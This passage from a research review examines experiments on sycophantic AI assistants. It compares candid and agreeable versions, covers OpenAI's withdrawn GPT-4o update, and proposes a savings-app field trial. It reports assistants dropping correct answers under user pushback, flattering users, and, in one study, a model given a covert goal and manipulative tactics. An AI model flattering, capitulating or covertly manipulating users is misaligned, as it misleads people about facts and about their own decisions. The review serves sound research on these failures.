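Naveed and Fain compared a wider range of assistants, all built on GPT-5.4-mini. They first tested the assistants without human participants. One test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. After the model answered, a simulated user repeatedly pressed it to accept a different answer. Another test used MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge questions, with no user opinion attached.

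In a separate online study, 200 people in the US talked with a randomly assigned assistant about three proposals: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They reported their opinion and confidence before and after each discussion, then rated the assistant on five-point scales.

| Assistant | Knowledge questions right | Right after pushback | Respect, compared with candid | Satisfaction, compared with candid | Discussions that lowered confidence |
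|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 53.0% | 81.9% | | | 13.9% |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 | 3.6% |
| Mildly agreeable | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 | 7.0% |
| Strongly agreeable | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 | 9.7% |

All four assistants had about the same knowledge, since their scores on the knowledge questions barely differ. The agreeable ones lost accuracy because they gave up right answers under pressure. The result was similar in a test that presented 1,591 conflicts from both sides. The strongly agreeable assistant told both parties they weren't at fault in 63% of the conflicts, compared with 25% for the default assistant and 19% for the candid one.

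People rated the candid assistant clearly lower than each of the others for respect and satisfaction, and trusted it 0.52 points less than the default (95% interval 0.25 to 0.78). Neither agreeable assistant scored detectably higher than the default on any of these ratings. With about 50 people per assistant, the study could have missed differences smaller than about a quarter of a point.

People changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, and this rate differed little between assistants. Their confidence rose by 0.38 points on average, with no detectable difference between the four assistants. But confidence fell more often after discussions with the candid assistant, where the adjusted odds of a fall were about five times those with the default assistant (interval 1.92 to 13.56).

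This last result is fragile. If the groups were equal in size, it rests on a comparison of about 20 discussions with five, and the overall test across the four assistants narrowly missed significance after correction (*p* = 0.056). Falls in confidence also didn't consistently follow the assistants' level of agreeableness, because there were more of them with the strongly agreeable assistant than with the default. A fall in confidence isn't necessarily bad, since someone who was too sure about the four-day week ought to become less sure, but the study provided no way to identify those people.

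Naveed and Fain call their main finding an "accuracy-approval gap", but they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. The participants who disliked the candid assistant were discussing matters of opinion. They might have rated it higher if they had seen it keep a correct answer that the others abandoned. When the same assistants gave feedback on emails, the final drafts were not detectably better with the candid one.

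The candid assistant's manner may also have lowered users' approval of it. It was instructed to skip unnecessary praise, keep its answers short and point out flaws even when nobody had asked, while both agreeable assistants were instructed to be warm. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate people's reactions to disagreement from reactions to how the assistant expressed it.

### When flattery costs trust

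Two other experiments varied the assistant's manner or used more obvious flattery. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss driverless cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Half the participants got a version that switched to their view once they stated it, and the others got one that kept presenting both sides. Within each half, the assistant either complimented them or kept a neutral, professional tone.

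| Perceived authenticity, out of 7 | Moves to the user's view | Keeps presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Pays compliments | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

An AI that agreed with participants seemed less genuine to them than a balanced one if it also complimented them, but more genuine if it didn't. One participant compared the complimentary, agreeing version to a "yes man". Another, who had the neutral version that agreed with him, thought it agreed because he was making good points. People may therefore find it harder to recognise agreement as sycophancy when it comes without compliments.

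The pattern only just reached significance (*p* = 0.033), and participants barely noticed the compliments. They rated the complimentary versions 4.97 and the neutral ones 4.81 for traits such as warmth and friendliness. Sun and Wang conclude that flattery combined with agreement lowers trust, but they infer this from a statistical model in which perceived authenticity affects trust, and they didn't assign authenticity at random. The discussions didn't significantly change attitudes to driverless cars overall.

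Cheng and colleagues found something similar in one of their vignette experiments. A reply that took the reader's side raised trust in the adviser's integrity by about 0.6 points, compared with one that didn't, when both were written in a machine-like tone. The estimates imply almost no increase when the tone was friendly. The difference between the two tones was barely significant, and tone had no detectable effect on ratings of quality or on readers' willingness to return.

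An early experiment suggests that people who want a fact do object to an assistant that agrees with them. In *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), 100 people answered three questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. They gave a first answer, checked it with either standard ChatGPT or a version designed to agree with them, then gave a final answer. They had to use the assistant for the first question but could ignore it afterwards. Of those given standard ChatGPT, 94% used it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 58% of those given the agreeing version.

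Of the 16 people who followed the agreeing version without ever learning the correct answers, 15 said its responses were unreliable or inaccurate. Following it took little effort, since it endorsed the answer they had already given.

Carro describes the agreement as highly exaggerated, and many participants recognised it as abnormal. She also excluded 70 of 170 people, some because they hadn't followed instructions and others because the agreeing version had malfunctioned and prioritised accuracy. The experiment therefore shows how people react to blatant agreement on factual questions, but it provides little evidence about the subtler agreement of ordinary assistants.

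### Whether approval levels off

These apparently conflicting results would be consistent if approval rose between a candid assistant and an ordinary one and then levelled off. Cheng and colleagues compared an assistant about as agreeable as ordinary models with one that disapproved of everyone. Ibrahim and colleagues compared an agreeable assistant with a neutral one, from which they had removed the validation that models usually add. In both studies, the less agreeable assistant was below the ordinary level, and people preferred the more agreeable one. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a roughly ordinary assistant with a more agreeable one, which people liked slightly less. Carro's assistant was much more agreeable than ordinary models, and 42% of its users stopped consulting it or rejected its answers at some point.

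Naveed and Fain's opinion study is the only one that compares all three assistants (candid, default and strongly agreeable), and it shows the same pattern. Satisfaction was 0.64 points higher with the default than with the candid assistant. It was about 0.12 points lower with the strongly agreeable assistant than with the default, a difference that could easily be chance. In the tests without participants, accuracy under pushback fell by 22 percentage points from the candid assistant to the default, and by another 51 from the default to the strongly agreeable one. If the satisfaction results held in ordinary use, companies would lose approval by making assistants candid but gain none by making them more agreeable than they are now.

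The levelling off may occur because default models are already near the maximum in some respects. Naveed and Fain also compared each assistant's feedback on a piece of work with and without a remark that the user really liked it. When the tone differed, the default assistant was more positive after the remark 95% of the time, compared with 90% to 92% for the two agreeable assistants and 65% for the candid one.

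The pattern still rests mostly on comparing studies that differ in topic, model and rating scale. People discussing a quarrel may want more support than people estimating a tax bill, so the level at which approval stops rising could vary between topics. It's also unclear whether candour has to be unpopular. In Cheng and colleagues' vignettes, replies that sided against the reader got lower ratings even when their tone was friendly, which suggests that disagreement itself lowers approval. But those replies always condemned the reader, and a candid assistant would often have agreed with them.

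### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update illustrates the risk of training a model on users' approval. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, it made several changes, including adding a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

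Before release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally showed good results, but none of the tests it required for a launch tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, mainly in its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the approval of the small number of users in the live test and released the model.

The release began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, says that qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects. The company has since said it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when live tests look good.

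Because the live test measured users' approval rather than the quality of their decisions, it could not have detected harm to those decisions even with far more participants. OpenAI hasn't published the figures, so it's impossible to say how much users preferred the update or whether their approval would have lasted. The episode is good evidence that approval can mislead a company about a model's behaviour.

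*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, make value judgements for them or take over personal decisions. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual.

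But the share fell well below the usual level when users appeared to have adopted the assistant's value judgements or acted on its advice. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, saying "it wasn't me". People may therefore approve of advice when they receive it but change their minds once they see the results. These data are observational and cover more than sycophancy, since an assistant can write someone's messages without flattering them.

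### Ratings and outcomes side by side

Only two of the studies that varied agreement recorded both ratings and performance on tasks with right answers, and neither found that people preferred the assistant that helped them less. In Bo and colleagues' debugging experiment, students fixed far more errors with the less agreeable chatbot and also rated their improvement as greater. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people liked the more sycophantic assistant slightly less, and its effect on their accuracy was no better and possibly worse. The clearest evidence that people prefer agreement comes from conversations about personal matters, where nobody has established which assistant's users made better decisions.

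| Study | Rating | Outcome | Both measured in the same people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Agreeable replies preferred to disapproving ones | Felt more in the right and less willing to make amends, with no test of who was right | Yes |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, choice experiment | 54.6% chose the agreeable assistant | None | No |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three-week trial | Agreeable assistant more helpful than neutral | Slightly less satisfied with social contact | Yes |
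| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic assistant slightly less useful and enjoyable | Choices moderated less, no detectable difference in accuracy | Yes |
| Naveed and Fain, opinion study | Candid assistant rated lowest, no gain beyond the default | Candid assistant most accurate under pushback | No, accuracy comes from tests without participants |
| Sun and Wang | Agreement seemed less authentic with compliments, more so without | No significant overall change in attitudes, and no right answer | Yes |
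| Carro | Less trust in a blatantly agreeing assistant | Accuracy of final answers not reported | No |
| Bo and colleagues | Students rated their improvement as greater with the less agreeable chatbot | 49.3% of the possible improvement, compared with 4.8% | Yes |
| OpenAI, live test | Users seemed to like the update | None | No |
| Sharma and colleagues | More thumbs-up for potentially harmful conversations | Fewer thumbs-up where users had acted on the advice | Partly, from signs within rated conversations, without random assignment |

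## What can mislead, and how a better trial would be built

Researchers can assign the assistants at random and match their tone, and still get misleading results because of what they record, who drops out or how few people take part. Most of these problems have remedies, but some remedies are expensive and a few conflict with each other.

### Intentions, small stakes and guesswork

What people say they will do is the easiest outcome to collect. Cheng and colleagues used such statements to measure willingness to repair a conflict, but the comparison is biased if people overstate their good intentions more with one assistant than with the other.

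Akbulut and colleagues recorded both opinions and actions, and the effects on the two often differed. Their nine studies compared Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, with static cards that also favoured one side. On public policy, the model changed more people's opinions than the cards did and made more people willing to sign a petition, but it had no detectable effect on their willingness to donate part of their bonus. On health, a version told to use manipulative tactics reversed more people's preference between two food supplements, but it had no detectable effect on how many gave up money to try one. Investments were the only topic on which the model changed both beliefs and what people did with their bonus. A study that measured only opinions would have missed these differences, so a better trial would record what people do, or at least ask them weeks later what they did.

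Low stakes also distort results, and it is hard to predict which way. People may follow advice carelessly when nothing depends on it, or they may find it easier to accept criticism of a plan they don't care about. Researchers can raise the stakes without raising the budget, since paying 1,000 people $3 each costs the same as picking ten of them at random to receive $300. Akbulut and colleagues instead had people divide an imaginary sum between two funds, then let them believe they could invest a real bonus of about $1 in the same proportions. The researchers explained at the end that the funds were invented and no money had been invested. Such deception makes a choice feel real, but it stops working once regular participants learn to expect it.

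Participants may also guess what a study is about and give the answers they think the researchers want. Someone who has read about flattering chatbots might rate an agreeable one as untrustworthy to show that she wasn't fooled. Conlon and Schwardmann told participants that chatbots might differ in conversational style, but not how. Each participant used both assistants, which makes the estimates more precise but also the difference easier to spot. Researchers can ask participants at the end what they thought the study was testing. They can also hint to one randomly chosen group that the researchers expect agreement to help, and to another that they expect it to hurt. If the two groups give similar answers, such guesses probably don't explain the results.

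### Dropout, graders and outside help

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but unequal dropout can undo this. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 200 with bad plans. The candid assistant changes nobody's mind, but it annoys 100 of the 200 in its group so much that they quit. Now 11% of the people left in that group have bad plans, compared with 20% in the other, so the candid assistant seems to have nearly halved the share of bad plans.

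Batista and Griffiths had planned to exclude everyone who didn't finish the 2-4-6 puzzle. When dropout differed between the groups, they used a language model to recover partial answers from unfinished conversations. After that, the difference in the share of people with a final guess narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.060), but the difference in the share with a final confidence rating remained significant. Researchers can also recalculate a result under the least favourable assumption about everyone who left. The best protection is an outcome that doesn't depend on people returning, such as a bank record.

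Language models now grade the answers in many of these experiments, and their mistakes matter most when the kind of answer being counted is rare. If 6% of answers are right and the grader wrongly accepts 5% of the others, the measured rate is almost 11%. Equal error rates in every group mostly make a real difference harder to detect, but a grader that is more likely to accept answers written in one group's style can create a difference where none exists.

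Changing the grader partway through is a smaller risk. Batista and Griffiths had preregistered Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge whether people found the rule, then used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite because it was cheaper and their university already offered it. There is no sign that the switch affected the results, but a researcher who can choose between graders after collecting the data could pick whichever gave the more striking result. It is safer to fix the model and its instructions in advance, hide from it which group each person was in, and have people grade a random sample from each group. Akbulut and colleagues tested their grader on 499 model replies with 5,401 human judgements. They used it only on conversations about public policy because they had not checked it on the other topics.

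Participants can also use outside AI. If people in the no-AI group consult ChatGPT, the groups become more alike and the study understates the assistant's effect. In a writing task, researchers may end up grading text written by another company's model. Akbulut and colleagues forbade participants to leave the browser window, mainly so that they couldn't look up the invented organisations. This also makes it harder to paste a question into a chatbot, but participants could still use a phone. Excluding suspected cheats afterwards can bring back the dropout problem if one assistant leads more people to cheat. In a field experiment, outside AI is part of people's ordinary lives, so researchers should measure how much people use it and keep everyone in the analysis.

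### Many tests and hand-picked tasks

A study that tests enough outcomes will nearly always find a significant result by chance. Akbulut and colleagues ran 24 main tests. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. They corrected for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test. They did not correct a later analysis of which manipulative tactics were associated with changes of mind, and they call it exploratory, so its results are hypotheses to test.

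The 2-4-6 experiment had ten preregistered predictions. The simplest correction for multiple tests divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Correcting for even two tests, the finding that people did worse with default GPT-5.1 than with sequences chosen to contradict their guesses (*p* = 0.043) would no longer be significant. The difference between default GPT-5.1 and random sequences (*p* < 0.001) would still be significant after correcting for all ten. Naming one primary outcome in advance avoids most of this problem.

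The choice of task can mislead readers just as badly, and no statistical correction reveals it. The coffee-buying task was the only one of Conlon and Schwardmann's 30 in which an ordinary assistant pushed people apart by a marginally significant amount. A team that had run only that task could have honestly reported that AI advice makes choices more extreme. To avoid this, Conlon and Schwardmann committed to someone else's list of tasks. A team that can run only one task can at least choose it before running any pilots and report how it chose.

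Nearly all the experiments on agreeable advice took place in rich Western countries, and their results may not hold elsewhere, just as results from one task may not hold for another. In Akbulut and colleagues' studies, 22 of 24 comparisons between participants in India and those in the UK or US showed a significant difference.

### Short sessions, new models and users who switch

Over months of use, people might learn to discount an agreeable assistant, or they might stop asking anyone else. A single-session experiment can't show which happens, so its result could overstate or understate the effect in ordinary life. Finding out would require a trial that follows people through repeated use over a longer period.

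Another problem for longer studies is that companies replace their models so quickly. Ibrahim and colleagues published their experiments in 2026 but used GPT-4o, which OpenAI first released in 2024. Their results can still hold for newer models if those models agree with people about as much and in similar ways. Researchers can check this cheaply by sending the same opening messages to current models, as Conlon and Schwardmann did. If a model changes during a trial, the team should switch all the groups on the same day, so that they always use the same version, and record the date.

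Someone who dislikes the candid assistant may also take the question to a different one. Excluding such people would repeat the dropout error, so researchers compare everyone by the group they were randomly assigned to, whichever assistant they used. This keeps the comparison fair but makes the measured effect smaller. If half the candid group never uses its assistant, and those people's outcomes don't change, the average effect is half as large as it would have been.

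People also talk to each other. If a woman with the candid assistant warns her husband, who is in the other group, about a bad investment, the two groups' results move closer together. Assigning whole households, classes or branches to the same assistant prevents most of this. But people in the same class tend to have similar results, so a trial of 70 classes gives a less precise estimate than one of 2,500 unconnected students.

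### How many people a study needs

Power is the chance that a study detects an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, using the 5% level of significance. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly

*n* per arm ≈ 15.7 / *d*²,

where *d* is the size of the effect in SD. The 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². An estimate has to lie 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, the extra 0.84 raises the chance of that happening to 80%, and the 2 is there because both groups' averages are uncertain. Since *d* is squared, an effect half as large takes four times as many people to find.

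| People per arm | Smallest effect that the study would find 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.56 SD |
| 100 | 0.40 SD |
| 392 | 0.20 SD |
| 1,000 | 0.13 SD |
| 6,300 | 0.05 SD |

The writing experiment by Naveed and Fain had about 50 people per arm. If candid feedback improved emails by 0.2 SD, a simple comparison of two groups that size would miss the effect about five times in six. To reach significance, the estimate would have to be at least 0.39 SD, about twice the true effect. Small studies therefore tend to miss modest effects or exaggerate them.

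Even fairly large trials can be underpowered. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial had about 340 people per arm, which by this formula is enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.21 SD, but one of its main results was an effect of 0.19 SD. If the true effect is 0.19 SD, an identical trial would miss it about three times in ten, so a failed replication would be weak evidence against the original result.

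Researchers can improve these odds without recruiting more people. If a measurement taken beforehand has a correlation of *r* with the outcome, adjusting for it multiplies the number of people needed by 1 − *r*². If first-draft scores correlate 0.7 with final-draft scores, for example, adjusting for them cuts the number by about half. Naveed and Fain adjusted for first drafts, so their experiment was probably more sensitive than the table suggests. Giving each person several tasks also helps. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,510 people do ten tasks each, and the standard error of their main result was 0.035 SD. Multiplying that by 2.8 (1.96 + 0.84) gives about 0.10 SD, the smallest change they could reliably detect in the gap between people with opposite leanings.

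Their test of accuracy was weaker because it used only seven of the 30 tasks. The interval around the more sycophantic assistant's effect on errors implies that they could reliably detect only effects of about 0.14 SD or larger, which is more than the 0.12 SD improvement from the ordinary assistant.

A result of "no significant difference" can mean that agreeableness has no important effect, or that the study was too small to detect one. The confidence interval helps distinguish the two. If researchers decide in advance that effects below 0.1 standard deviations (SD) are too small to matter, an interval from −0.04 to +0.05 SD is good evidence that there was no important effect. An interval from −0.3 to +0.4 SD is too wide to rule one out in either direction. The threshold should depend on how large an effect would matter to users. Batista and Griffiths treated any difference under 0.5 SD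 as equivalence, which is generous when many effects in this field are around 0.2 SD.

### Studies under way

In 2026, Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy were still running an experiment that varies the numerical and verbal sides of sycophancy independently. According to LaMontagne, the team first measures both kinds of sycophancy in leading models, then tests how far people's opinions shift when they use assistants tuned to different levels, and finally looks at the quality of their decisions.

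The simplest version of such a design has four groups. Two receive the AI's honest figure, one in a plain tone and one with praise. The other two receive a figure shifted towards their own view, again with or without praise. Every participant helps to test both the shift and the praise. Detecting whether praise makes a shifted figure more harmful takes about four times as many participants as detecting an effect of the same size from the shift or the praise alone.

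Aral, Raux and Zuo also ask people how confident they are at the start and how much they recognise the model's sycophancy. They suspect that the best level of sycophancy differs between people, so that an unsure new employee might benefit from encouragement that would irritate an experienced manager. But researchers can't assign confidence at random, and unconfident people differ from confident ones in other ways. A convincing test would randomly assign some people an assistant matched to their confidence and others an unmatched one, then compare how well the two groups decide.

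Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered a study that tries to separate agreement from accuracy. Their plan was for 800 Americans on Prolific to answer multiple-choice questions and see an AI's answer to most of them. When a participant is wrong, the AI behaves differently in the two groups:

| The AI's answer when the participant is wrong | High agreement | Low agreement |
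|---|---|---|
| Repeats the participant's wrong answer | 45% | 25% |
| Gives the correct answer | 44% | 47% |
| Gives a different wrong answer | 11% | 28% |

The AI is right almost equally often in both groups, so any difference between them should come from agreement rather than from missing information. Ordinary sycophancy probably does more damage than the agreement tested here, because a model that gives in to a user often abandons a correct answer. At the end, participants predict how many of ten further questions they will get right. The gap between their prediction and their score measures calibration directly, which most earlier experiments did not do. Half the participants also learn the correct answers before rating the AI, which should show whether people still like agreement once they know it was wrong. The experiment is online and does not test decisions from people's own lives.

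No field trial registered by December 2026 appears to vary how agreeable an assistant is, but several show that parts of such a trial are feasible. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues worked with a large European savings bank whose customers received investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI and a human together. They measured how far customers followed the advice. In *Chatbots as Idea Evaluation Sparring Partners*, Just (2025) registered a study that records how people assess an idea before and after discussing it with a chatbot, how confident they are, and whether the quality of their assessment changes.

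Chi et al. (2026), in *The Impact of AI Integration in Personal Finance Education*, are following about 2,500 students in 70 sections of a personal finance course until May 2027. They randomly choose which sections use ten custom-built chatbots, on topics from credit cards to mortgages. For students who consent, the researchers will also obtain credit records, including late payments and card debt. Because they randomize whole sections, the trial can reliably detect only effects of at least 0.14 to 0.22 SD, depending on how similar classmates are. Randomizing 2,500 students individually would lower the calculated minimum to 0.11 SD.

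Recruitment can also go wrong. d'Astous and Voigt (2026), in *Leveraging Technology to Enhance Access to Financial Advice*, planned to recruit 1,000 certified Canadian financial planners and give half of them access to AI. Customers would then choose investments with no advice, a planner's advice, advice from a planner who had AI, or advice from AI alone. In November 2026 the researchers reported that they couldn't find enough planners and would add at least 150 self-described financial advisers from Prolific. They now expect about 100 advisers in each group. In a simple comparison, this raises the smallest effect they can reliably detect from 0.18 to 0.40 SD, although collecting several recommendations from each adviser will lower it.

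### A trial inside a savings app

A better trial would test one real decision that many people make and leaves a clear record. Suppose a savings app offers an account that pays 3 percentage points more interest a year if customers lock their money away for six months. Anyone who takes money out early loses the extra interest and pays $100. Customers have to judge how much they can do without, and an agreeable assistant could easily encourage them to overestimate it.

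The trial should measure excessive caution as well as overconfidence. Otherwise, an assistant that frightened everyone would look like the best adviser. For example, if a woman has $5,000 and needs $1,500 for a car repair in the fourth month, the most she could have locked away without trouble is $3,500.

| Amount she locks away | Extra interest minus penalty | Loss compared with the best choice |
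|---|---|---|
| $4,500 | −$100.00 | $152.50 |
| $3,500 | +$52.50 | $0 |
| $2,000 | +$30.00 | $22.50 |

The preregistered primary outcome is the average loss after six months. The app can calculate the loss from its own records, including for people who never open the chat again. Bad luck, such as an unforeseeable repair, will be about equally common in every group. A few customers with huge balances could dominate the average, so the researchers should also set a cap on each customer's loss in advance.

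The app first asks customers to consent to the trial. It tells them that researchers are comparing versions of its assistant, that they will be assigned one at random, and that the team will study their account for six months. It doesn't mention agreeableness, since that would reveal the trial's purpose. An ethics board has to approve this omission, and customers must be able to leave and withdraw their data. Some people will refuse, so the results will apply most directly to those who consent.

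Before assignment, each customer states how much money she is leaning towards locking away and how likely she thinks she is to leave it untouched for six months. The app also estimates from her past spending how much she can safely spare, but keeps the estimate hidden. Recording the estimate before assignment lets the researchers identify who started out wrong without using anything that happened later.

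The trial randomly assigns a customer only when she asks for advice. She gets either the app's default assistant or a candid one that uses the same model, with the same account information and a similar tone. This keeps customers who would never have used the chat out of the groups. People with a joint account get the same assistant.

The researchers should not create an especially flattering version of the assistant. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause participants real harm, so they settled for small, apparent losses. The same principle rules out giving customers with real savings at stake an assistant built to be worse than the one they would otherwise have used. Comparing default with candid advice is easier to defend, because nobody gets less than the ordinary service and nobody yet knows which assistant leads to better decisions. Both groups also see the same plain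 warning about the $100 penalty before they confirm. The warning may shrink the difference between the assistants, but protecting customers matters more than finding a larger effect.

A no-AI group is acceptable if the assistant is new, because nobody loses a service they already had. The company can release the assistant in stages and give the last group an ordinary page of information for the first six months. If customers already rely on the assistant, taking it away is harder to justify, and the trial should leave out the no-AI group.

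During the trial, the researchers check every week that the two assistants still differ in how agreeable they are. They send both the same set of opening messages and count how often each supports the customer's leaning, and people review a sample of the scores. If an update makes the default assistant as candid as the other one, the trial no longer tests the effect of agreeableness, and weekly checks let the researchers find this out early.

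Right after deciding, the customer again states her chance of lasting six months without an early withdrawal. She can't know the result yet, so hindsight can't bias her answer. The researchers can compare these answers with the share of customers who succeed to tell whether one assistant leaves people more overconfident than the other. A small prize for accurate predictions would encourage honesty, but a large one would lead people to put off necessary withdrawals to win it.

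The trial needs about 6,300 people per arm to detect an overall effect of 0.05 SD, or about 19,000 in total if it includes a no-AI group. Recruiting that many would be hard for a university but not for a popular app. The researchers should also preregister a separate analysis of people whose first plan was too optimistic, because it could detect harm that would be missed in the overall average. If these people make up 30% of customers and candour helps only them, an overall effect of 0.05 SD means an effect of about 0.17 SD in this group. With about 1,900 of them per arm, the trial could reliably detect an effect as small as 0.09 SD in the group, provided their losses vary about as much as other people's.

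Finally, the trial needs rules for stopping early, and a committee independent of the company to apply them. The committee might look at the results when a third and then two-thirds of participants have completed their six months. Testing at the 5% level both times and again at the end would raise the chance of a false alarm to about 11%, so the early looks should require much stronger evidence, such as *p* < 0.001. If one assistant is clearly costing people money, the company should stop assigning it and waive the penalty for customers who used it. A serious factual error, such as telling people that early withdrawals are free, should stop the trial immediately, without a statistical test. High satisfaction ratings should not justify ending it early. Once the last account has matured, the researchers should tell all participants what the two assistants were and let them choose between the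 two.
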